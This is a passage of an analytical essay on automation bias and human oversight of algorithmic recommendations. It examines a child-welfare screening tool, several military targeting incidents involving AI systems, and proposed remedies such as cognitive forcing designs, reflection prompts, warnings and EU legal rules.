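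The screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They seem to have used the scores while continuing to judge the cases themselves. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. That change matters because screeners who ignored the scores and used only their own judgement would also have agreed more often with accurate scores than with wrong ones.

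The screeners were well placed to do so because they hear what the caller reports and can look up the family's history, which gives them evidence that does not come from the score. This fits the argument that human oversight is more plausible when people have information of their own. The errors also occurred during ordinary work, with children's safety at stake, unlike the errors that experimenters plant in puzzles.

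The study shows what the screeners decided, but not how they reasoned. One may have suspected a score was wrong, while another may have found the caller's account so alarming that a low score made no difference to her. In both cases the screener formed her own view of the child's situation and acted on it. The result also describes averages, so some screeners may have followed every score they saw.

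Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override a score, but they risked far less than a doctor who disagrees with NarxCare. That may be one reason they overrode scores, though a hotline differs from a pain clinic in many other ways. A county could test this by removing the need for approval in some of its offices. If pressure had been holding the screeners back, those offices would override more of the wrong scores. If overrides of correct scores rose by as much, the requirement had probably been preventing mistaken overrides as well as sound ones.

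## What reports on military incidents show

The screeners in Allegheny County could compare a score with what the caller had told them. Soldiers who act on a machine's recommendation often have less information, and sometimes only a minute to decide. Official inquiries and journalists have described cases in which such recommendations led soldiers to kill the wrong people, or nearly to board a foreign ship by mistake. The stakes in these cases were real, unlike those in experiments, but nobody recorded what the soldiers thought before they saw the machine's output. It is therefore hard to tell whether a soldier gave up a judgement or never had the chance to form one.

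### Patriot crews in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can shoot them down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot, linked the shootdowns to automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues, who cite her, say the operators complied with the system's threat classification even though they had noticed some of its displays were wrong. By this account, the crews showed strong automation bias.

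The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 report on the loss of the Tornado describes a harder decision. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the crew thought it was heading for them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not easily compare their radar picture with other units'.

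The crew did make a check, and the result matched the system's label. Whether they should still have doubted the label depends on which faults they had seen before. If they had already seen the system label friendly aircraft as missiles, they had a specific reason to distrust it here. Unrelated faults would have shown them that the system was imperfect, but would have given them little reason to think it was wrong about this aircraft.

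They might also have considered how few missiles there were compared with friendly aircraft. Suppose the radar misclassifies 1 friendly flight in 5,000 as a missile. If 40,000 friendly flights pass and the enemy fires 10 missiles, all of which the radar classifies correctly, 8 of its 18 missile alarms will be false. A crew who knew this would hesitate before firing. But the British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats, and had not prepared them for the particular threats in Iraq or for false alarms.

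The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. An operator with this training may have followed the system because the Army taught her to, rather than because she had compared its output with her own judgement and decided it was better. She had the authority to hold fire, but without training on false alarms she lacked some of the skill she needed to use that authority.

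### Approving names from Lavender

A Patriot crew has only a minute to decide because a missile may be about to hit them. Israeli intelligence officers have described even faster decisions in Gaza, made without any such emergency. The decisions involved Lavender, software that the Israeli army used to mark people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an account of it based on interviews with six unnamed officers. They said that early in the war, personnel often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One said he had contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes that +972 also reported evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

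The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its analysts had to examine each target independently. The last claim is compatible with the officers' account, since an army can require independent examination without giving analysts time for it. The denial that an AI system identified militants is harder to reconcile with what the officers said.

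Some writers have described the approvals as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues disagree, because they think people are biased only if they could reasonably have checked the machine's recommendation against the evidence. An officer who has 20 seconds cannot read a file or question its sources. If the officers lacked time to verify a target or to act on what they found, Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

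On this account, the blame lies with whoever set the pace. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can approve 1,000 in under six hours. At half an hour each, the same names would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 officers. An army that wanted its officers to exercise judgement could have given them more time per name by assigning more officers or accepting fewer targets.

Overtrust does not explain the commanders' decision well either. According to +972, the army got the 10 percent figure from its own check of a sample, and then authorised wide use of the system. If so, the commanders did not overestimate Lavender's accuracy. They expected about 100 of every 1,000 names to be wrong and decided that this was acceptable. Their trust may have been well calibrated, in which case their fault was giving too little weight to the people wrongly marked. They exercised judgement, however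 badly, while the officers who approved each name had hardly any part in the decision.

Misuse by commanders does not rule out bias among the officers. An officer who had time to look further but still approved each name in 20 seconds would show weak automation bias. The man who called himself a stamp of approval had at least noticed what his role had become. His autonomy depends heavily on whether he had tried to do more or could have refused, which the phrase alone does not show. Anyone who accepts the dignity argument will object to his approvals even where the names were correct.

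### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and said that two US cruise missiles had hit the school. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

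US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with help from Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. The drafting matters for autonomy because an officer who is asked why he approved a target can answer fluently from the draft without ever having thought about the reasons in it.

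Outdated data probably caused the strike on the school. The site had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, and the school later had its own website. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry.

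#### Whether Maven chose the school

Nobody has publicly established that Maven nominated the school. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the human analysts behind the target lists. The compound was probably on a list that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had compiled over decades. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) recounts that a former senior defence official likewise warned the Washington Post against assuming that Maven had nominated the site.

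Later reporting gives Maven a larger role. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that the site was among those Maven had recommended for attack on the first day. Both accounts could be true, since human analysts may have put the compound on the list years earlier and Maven may then have picked it for the opening strikes. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late October, so this reconstruction rests on unnamed sources.

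#### What the reviewers could check

An essay in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. But this is the average gap between strikes, which is a poor measure of how long anyone spent on a target, because different teams can work at the same time and start before the war begins. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on Bloomberg, says that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days. If 20 teams had worked around the clock for three days, they could have spent almost an hour and a half on each target. That is enough time to search for a school's website, though perhaps not to question every assumption about the target.

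Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders reviewed the proposed target, and all reportedly remained confident that it was military. Albergotti explains that reviewers who noticed an anomaly could have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images, but that without one they had little reason to doubt the old classification. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison, or whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

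Adding reviewers helps much less when they all rely on the same information. Suppose each of five reviewers has an even chance of noticing that a target is a school. If they work from separate evidence, all five will miss only about 3 schools in 100. If they all rely only on the same outdated entry, which describes a school as a barracks, all five will miss it. Each may reason carefully from the entry, and the later reviewers may be reassured that the earlier ones found nothing wrong.

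The Pentagon had also weakened a more independent check. Specialists in civilian harm are supposed to look for risks that the people choosing targets have missed. Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the school site.

#### Whether the reviewers trusted Maven too much

Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. According to The New Indian Express, some personnel expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. The staff may therefore have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not think it was meant to provide.

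This would be an error of omission. A reviewer who thinks Maven flags old data will take the lack of a flag as evidence that the data are current. If she could easily have found the school online and did not look, she showed weak automation bias. If she had hundreds of other targets to review that day, the blame might lie with whoever set her workload rather than with her, under the standard that Jovchevski and colleagues apply to Lavender.

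There were good reasons to check Maven's output before relying on it. According to Pentagon data that Livingstone cites, its accuracy at identifying objects was about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier, and they measure object recognition, whereas the error at Minab concerned what a building was for. A separate experimental system that the US Air Force described in 2021 was right about 25 percent of the time while its stated confidence was 90 percent, so its users could not have relied on that confidence to tell when it was wrong.

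The same mistake could have happened without AI. The Decoder notes that target data in Syria were sometimes 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error, because it can take in far more information than the human-led system, and even an internet search could have revealed the school. Maven may have contributed mainly through speed. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. If planners had worked by hand, they might have attacked fewer sites on the first day, but nobody can tell whether the school would have been among them.

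#### What changed afterwards

Palantir later added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and look for information that could disqualify a target. Central Command also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Some of the staff had apparently assumed that Maven already did this kind of checking.

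The new functions could reduce errors and independent judgement at the same time. Suppose human reviewers alone would catch 30 of every 100 outdated entries, and the new functions catch 90. If the reviewers keep looking just as hard, and their misses are unrelated to the software's, the two together will catch 93. If the reviewers stop looking because the software now does it, the total will be 90, still three times what people would catch alone. An army that counted only errors would therefore have little reason to object if its reviewers stopped looking.

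Commanders also have to judge whether a campaign is working, which they cannot do just by checking individual targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month but had no conclusive victory by late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Annett and Giordano expect a similar change, in which commanders come to value whatever their data systems measure. Feldstein's view is one critic's opinion, though, and leaders may have valued speed long before they had Maven.

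US officials have stressed that people made the final decisions. The head of Central Command said that humans would always decide what to shoot, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final call at Minab. Neither statement establishes whether the person who approved the strike had independent grounds for doing so. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. A US directive on autonomous weapons already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which goes beyond formal approval.

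### The report on the Chinese ship

Some officers have nearly acted on a machine's mistake without knowing that a machine was involved. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an incident in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept it.

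Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* recounts the events, relying on the same CNN story. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed troops were getting ready to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot that got the cargo wrong, and the military called off the operation.

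Keating considers the analyst's conduct a textbook case of automation bias, but whether it was depends on what the analyst could have checked. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst gave the chatbot the signals intelligence and the public information. If so, the analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with that material. If the chatbot found the material itself, as the Hindustan Times version suggests, the analyst may never have seen it. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has said publicly whether the analyst noticed the error before the report circulated. Noticing it and sending the report anyway would have been much worse than trusting a machine too much.

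The officers who received the report, by contrast, thought they were reading an analyst's work, so they could not have followed it out of excessive respect for machines. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN story, describes the standard format as one that military officials trust. They presumably trust it because they expect an analyst to have examined the report's sources.

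Hiding the chatbot's role therefore prevented the officers from adjusting their trust. Suppose analysts identify a ship's cargo correctly in 98 reports out of 100, and chatbots in 80. An officer who does not know that a chatbot identified the cargo will expect 2 errors in 100 reports when he should expect 20. Even if he is an excellent judge of both analysts and chatbots, he cannot use what he knows about chatbots. This fails Raz's requirement that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, because the officer does not know which authority he is relying on.

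Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. Some officials told CNN that AI has also put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and that younger analysts, who are used to these tools, are more likely to trust them without questioning them enough. If that is right, some of these analysts may never learn to trace a claim to its source, which is the kind of deskilling that worries Bainbridge and Vallor most.

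### Why the failures differ

The four cases involve different failures, although critics often use all of them to argue against relying on AI or automation in war.

| Case | Time to decide | What people could check | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | About a minute | The aircraft's identification signal, and any earlier faults they had noticed | Deference that the Army had taught |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds, according to officers | Little beyond whether the target was a man | No time to judge |
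| Maven at Minab | Days, for over 1,000 targets | Public information and newer images, if anyone looked | Outdated data |
| Chinese ship | Unclear | The intelligence behind the report | Hidden use of a chatbot |

An extra hour would have helped more in some cases than in others. The Patriot crew could have contacted other units and probably learned that the aircraft was British. The officers using Lavender could have read a file, assuming commanders didn't give them more names instead. At Minab, rereading the target's entry would have changed nothing, because the entry was wrong. The officers who received the report on the ship needed a reason to check it more than they needed time.

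Greater scepticism about machines would also have had mixed results. It might have helped the Patriot crew and the Central Command staff who expected Maven to catch old data. It would have done little for an officer with 20 seconds and no other information. The officers preparing to board the ship could have deeply distrusted chatbots and still believed the report.

The failures also affect different parts of autonomy. A Patriot crew whose training leaves out false alarms lacks competence when it matters most. An officer who must approve a name every 20 seconds may be competent but have no real option to use that competence, so he has lost agency in Prunkl's sense. The reviewers at Minab and the officers who received the ship report may have judged competently and for their own reasons, but from false information. If so, they still exercised their own judgement when they made mistakes with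 terrible or nearly terrible results.

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of someone who did not defer to a machine's warning. In 1983 he was on duty when a Soviet early-warning system detected what looked like an American missile launch. He correctly judged the alarm to be false and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later told interviewers that the system had shown only a handful of missiles, and that he would have expected many more in a real first strike.

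Keating points out that people who want to keep a human in the loop often seem to have someone like Petrov in mind. Petrov had an independent character, but he also knew something about nuclear strategy that gave him a reason, independent of the warning system, to doubt the alarm. If he had been shown the database entry for Minab, with no older image to compare and no sign that anything had changed, he might well have approved the strike.

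His fame also depends on the outcome. If the missiles had been real, he would have exercised the same judgement, but people would remember him as the officer who ignored the warning. He said afterwards that he had been far from certain. His case shows that a person can reject a machine's warning under enormous pressure, but not how often people do so or how often they are right to.

### What inquiries and anonymous sources can establish

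An official inquiry can question witnesses and examine equipment to establish how long a crew had to decide, what the system displayed and what the Army had taught them. These facts show whether anyone in that position could have judged independently. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado is valuable mainly because it provides such details about an actual crew. The crew had a minute to decide, one check had failed, and they were poorly prepared for a false alarm.

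What an operator was thinking is much harder to establish. Suppose investigators ask a missile crew member, who now knows he killed an ally, whether he believed the classification or merely complied with it. Admitting doubts would invite the question of why he fired. If he denies having any, he may be telling the truth, or he may have convinced himself afterwards. A log shows that he pressed the button 40 seconds after the alarm, but he could have spent that time thinking hard or waiting for instructions.

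AI could make this part of an inquiry even harder. The essay in War on the Rocks cites the American review of a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can trace how a system arrives at the targets it recommends, investigators cannot reconstruct its part of the decision. They could still question the people who approved the target, but those who relied on the system may have no reasoning of their own to report.

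Institutions also have an interest in what their inquiries find and when the findings are published. Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publishing the Minab investigation until after the November midterm elections. The officials who bought the software might be embarrassed if investigators found that it caused the strike, but blaming people would raise questions about why the Pentagon had cut the staff who check for civilian harm.

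Anonymous sources can reveal what an institution would rather hide. Without them, the public would know very little about how officers used Lavender, and perhaps nothing about the Chinese ship. But readers cannot judge the motives of a source they cannot identify. An official who had opposed Maven might exaggerate how much people trusted it, and one who had championed it might prefer to blame an old database. Semafor's account in March and Bloomberg's later in the year differ in emphasis in roughly this way, though Bloomberg's sources may simply have known more.

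The number of reports on an incident is a poor guide to how well it has been confirmed. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous people. Newspapers in several countries retold the story, but all their accounts depend on those four people. Reviews of the Minab target seem to have depended on one database in the same way. The claim that the incident "almost started a war" comes from a single source. Boarding the ship might have led to fighting, or to a diplomatic protest and an apology.

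Sources are more useful when they describe their own conduct. The Israeli officer who said that he had added only a stamp of approval was in a better position than any investigator to know whether he had thought about the names. He could have been wrong about himself or wanted to shift responsibility to the software, but his statement is still direct evidence of how he used his judgement. The statement that "some personnel" trusted Maven too much is weaker evidence, because it is someone else's opinion of what they believed, formed after everyone knew about the school.

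Incidents also reach the public because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how people usually behave. A reviewer who noticed a school on a target list and had it removed would probably go unreported. To learn whether reviewers were exercising judgement, investigators would need to know how many of Maven's recommendations the reviewers rejected, and whether they rejected bad ones more often than good ones. If they had rejected 200 of 1,200 proposed targets, mostly for sound reasons, they were judging for themselves even though they missed the school, but if they had rejected none, their approval of the school would look much more like habit.

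## Proposals to preserve judgement, and how well they have worked

Designers, employers and lawmakers have proposed ways to keep people from approving a machine's recommendations out of habit. Designers can test their proposals cheaply by changing what appears on a screen, so most trials concern software. Researchers know much less about the effects of changing people's jobs, and less still about laws.

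### Explaining the recommendation

Explaining a system's recommendations does not reliably stop people from accepting wrong ones, and sometimes makes them accept more, according to a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues cited by Jovchevski and colleagues. The hope was that explanations might let users see when the system's reasoning was faulty. Similarly, participants in earlier work by Dzindolet's group trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might err.

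*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely study each explanation. Instead, it suggests, they form a general impression of the system's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve.

Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A doctor can take the patient's pulse if a sepsis alert gives a pulse of 140 as its reason, but if the reason is a pattern across forty readings, she may have to assess the patient from scratch to know whether the pattern means anything.

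### Asking for the person's answer first

*Cognitive forcing functions* are designs that interrupt people before they can accept a recommendation. In the answer-first version, the user records her own judgement before she sees the machine's. This directly counters weak automation bias, because she has to look at the evidence to answer. It should also reduce anchoring, since she doesn't start from the machine's figure.

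Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others saw the recommendation only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. These three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the results below combine them.

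| | Right ingredient found, all meals | Right ingredient found when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Recommendation and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people with the forcing designs did much better than those who saw its recommendation immediately, but much worse than people with no AI. Their overall results hardly improved. The AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, so the averages imply that with the forcing designs, people found about 67 percent of the ingredients it got right, compared with about 72 percent without them. This gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, the designs worked partly by making people more reluctant to take advice, even when it was good.

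Participants also tended to give lower ratings to the designs that protected them best from the AI's errors. A hospital that let its doctors choose between two versions of a program might therefore end up with the one that made them less careful.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave the answer-first design a harder test. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to judge 40 recorded heart sounds. Half of the participants went through these steps for each recording:

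1. The screen shows the patient's sex and age group, and the point on the chest where the recording comes from.
2. The recording plays, alongside two graphs of the sound. The physician can replay it as often as she likes.
3. She marks the sound as normal or abnormal and rates her confidence.
4. The AI's recommendation appears, and she can listen again.
5. She gives her final answer and rates her confidence again.
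6. After every fifth recording, she rates her trust in the AI.

The other half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording, and answered once. Everyone had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate in testing. In the experiment, it was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the ten after that, and none of the last ten, for which the graphs did not match the sound.

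Answering first did not help. On the last ten recordings, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52 percent of their final answers right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so every mistake matched the AI's answer. The answer-first group's unaided answers had not become less accurate, so some of them had recorded the right answer and then switched to the AI's.

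This is better evidence of deference than the experiment on pathologists, who made their two estimates two weeks apart, because a physician is unlikely to have forgotten an answer she gave a minute ago. But changing her answer may have been reasonable at first, given the accuracy figure she had read.

The physicians also became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with the AI came to doubt themselves rather than the AI. If so, something like metacognitive deskilling began within forty recordings.

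Only 6 of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, though the answer-first group could have detected the change from how often they disagreed with it. Suppose a physician is right 80 percent of the time and the AI 96 percent, and their errors are independent. They should disagree about roughly 2 recordings in 10. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree about 8 in 10. Software could count the disagreements and alert the physician when there were too many. She would then know that something had changed, but would still have to find out whether she or the AI was at fault.

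*AI Watchdog* cites another failure, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs did particularly little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. When the AI was wrong, forcing designs helped both groups identify the right ingredient to replace, but only those who enjoy effortful thinking became significantly better at also choosing the best replacement.

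### Questions and warnings

A *reflection machine* is a program that questions the user about a decision instead of recommending one. Before a doctor accepts a sepsis alert, it might ask her what else could explain the fever, or point out that the patient's blood pressure doesn't fit the diagnosis. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend such programs where automation bias is strong. A doctor who has to explain how she interprets the contrary evidence is more likely to form her own view.

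A reflection machine could be biased too. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the risk is smaller because it asks questions rather than stating facts. But questions also direct people's attention. If a program always asked the emergency nurse about infection and never about pain, it could change her priorities much as a ranking would. Staff may also come to answer the questions as mechanically as they used to click "approve". The paper acknowledges this danger and suggests unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on what the user has written.

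Evidence on reflection machines is still at an early stage. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) classified questions that a program could ask clinicians and discussed them briefly with two medical and three educational researchers. Those discussions cannot show whether the questions improve decisions.

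*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or even worse. Like the people who judged meals, participants misjudged which design would help them most, as they thought the question about changing a step was more helpful.

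*Defeaters* address the lack of failure signals with information that gives the user a reason to doubt a particular output. An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the system's reliability, for instance by warning that a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. A *rebutting* defeater offers evidence for a different answer, such as laboratory results that suggest another disease. Buijsman and colleagues propose that software flag prescriptions from vets, so that a doctor using NarxCare could see that a patient had bought painkillers for her dog.

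Defeaters are useful only if they appear in the right cases. In the earlier example, a system makes 30 errors on 50 unusual patients and 19 on 950 ordinary ones. If a detector flagged 45 of the unusual patients and, by mistake, 95 of the ordinary ones, the 140 flagged charts would contain about 29 errors. A doctor with time to check 50 charts would catch about 10 errors by picking at random from the flagged ones, compared with 2 or 3 by picking from all 1,000. But the system would have been right in about four in five of the flagged cases, and she might start to ignore the warnings.

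Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that empirical evidence on defeaters is lacking. The closest trials are three experiments in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which found that general warnings reduced how far people adopted an AI's biases. Warnings worked better when their wording emphasised the AI's risk of error. Saying that a system is wrong 20 percent of the time gives the same information as saying that it is right 80 percent of the time, so people who respond differently to the two statements are not responding only to the evidence. A general warning can correct overtrust, but it does not indicate which recommendations are wrong, so people still need another way to decide when to check.

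All these tools take time. A reflection machine's question that took a minute to answer would use up all the time the Patriot crew had. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that such tools do not suit decisions that people must make in seconds, and suggest using them at earlier stages of a military operation. Officers could then question their assumptions while setting a system's limits, as the ship's captain did when she restricted where her defences could fire. According to the officers' account of Lavender, the army itself set the pace, so it could have allowed time for such questions.

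### Changing the work

Employers can also hold people accountable for their decisions. In a study published in 2000, Linda Skitka's group told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues report that these participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission than those who were accountable only for a separate task, tracking a target on the screen, or for nothing at all. People apparently pay attention to whatever they will have to answer for, so a hospital that judged doctors by how quickly they cleared alerts could make automation bias worse.

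Accountability has other limits. In 1989 Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that accountable people gave more weight to both relevant and irrelevant information. Outside a simulation, people also learn which decisions will get them into trouble. The Canadian judges who used risk scores to protect themselves were probably worried about being held accountable for going against a score rather than for being wrong. To reward accuracy, an employer has to find out which decisions were right, including those that nobody complained about.

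Regular practice without the machine is a remedy for deskilling. Buijsman and colleagues compare it to the training pilots and doctors already do to maintain their skills, and think it matters most for people who are still learning and for high-risk work in which people and AI do the same task. They know of no results on whether such training also makes up for missing failure signals.

The colonoscopy studies suggest that unaided work may not be enough. The Polish doctors still did many colonoscopies without AI, but their unaided detection rate fell, though perhaps for other reasons. The kind of practice also matters. The airline pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had mostly kept their manual flying skills, so they would probably have gained more from navigating without the flight computer than from extra flying by hand.

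Doctors who practise on real patients without the machine could make mistakes it would have prevented. The answer-first design is a compromise, although it did not help the physicians catch a failing AI. A hospital could use it for one chart in ten, so that doctors regularly made their own diagnoses but could still correct them with the machine's help. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that requiring an independent assessment may preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes longer.

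Buijsman and colleagues would prefer to change what people do. They argue that people do badly when their main job is to correct a machine, and cite a study in which consultants' problem-solving was 23 percent worse when a language model wrote the first draft. They contrast this with a 2023 breast cancer screening trial by Dembrower and colleagues, in which AI replaced one of the usual two radiologists. The remaining radiologist read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a woman was assessed further if either the radiologist or the AI flagged her. This saved work and found more cancers.

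Suppose the radiologist misses 20 cancers in 100, the AI misses 15, and their errors are independent. Together they will miss 3. The radiologist also exercises her judgement on every scan, because she has no recommendation to follow. But she has less authority than before, since she can no longer clear a scan on her own.

The same rule would be disastrous for air strikes, because a false alarm from either the person or the machine would be enough to kill someone. An army could instead require both to identify a target independently. This would help only if they used separate evidence, which the reviewers at Minab apparently did not.

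Armed forces often divide work according to what people and machines are each thought to do best. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, objects that this treats their strengths as fixed. Giving a machine the tasks it does well can also leave people with the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought impossible. The objection applies less to the screening trial, where the radiologist kept the whole task. It does apply to French and Lindsay's option generator if officers who no longer draw up plans become worse at judging them.

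### Rules that require human judgement

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government said that the appropriate level depends on the context, and that people need not control a weapon manually if they exercise judgement over how, when, where and why to use it.

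This allows for judgement in advance, which is sometimes the only kind possible. But the phrase sets no minimum time or information for a decision, so an army could claim that 20 seconds was appropriate. The directive is also about weapons, and it is doubtful whether it covers planning software such as Maven. Bode adds that keeping a human in the loop tends to draw attention to the end of the process and away from earlier stages such as preparing data. At Minab, the crucial mistake was in a database that nobody had corrected for years.

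The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it (quoted in Fischer, 2024, *Promoting Decision-Making Autonomy Through Reflection*). Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

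These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, so how well they work in practice is not yet known. Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, because awareness, like a general warning, does not show people which output is wrong.

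The EU's Court of Justice has taken a different approach by asking how much people rely on a machine. In a case it decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave her a poor score. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to people with poor scores.

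Under the ruling, a company cannot escape the law just by having a person approve its software's output. But the test is about the score's influence, not the loan officer's autonomy. An officer who had studied the scores and found them more reliable than her own judgement would also draw strongly on them. The ruling protects the applicant whether or not the officer thought about the case.

### Whether people can do what the rules ask

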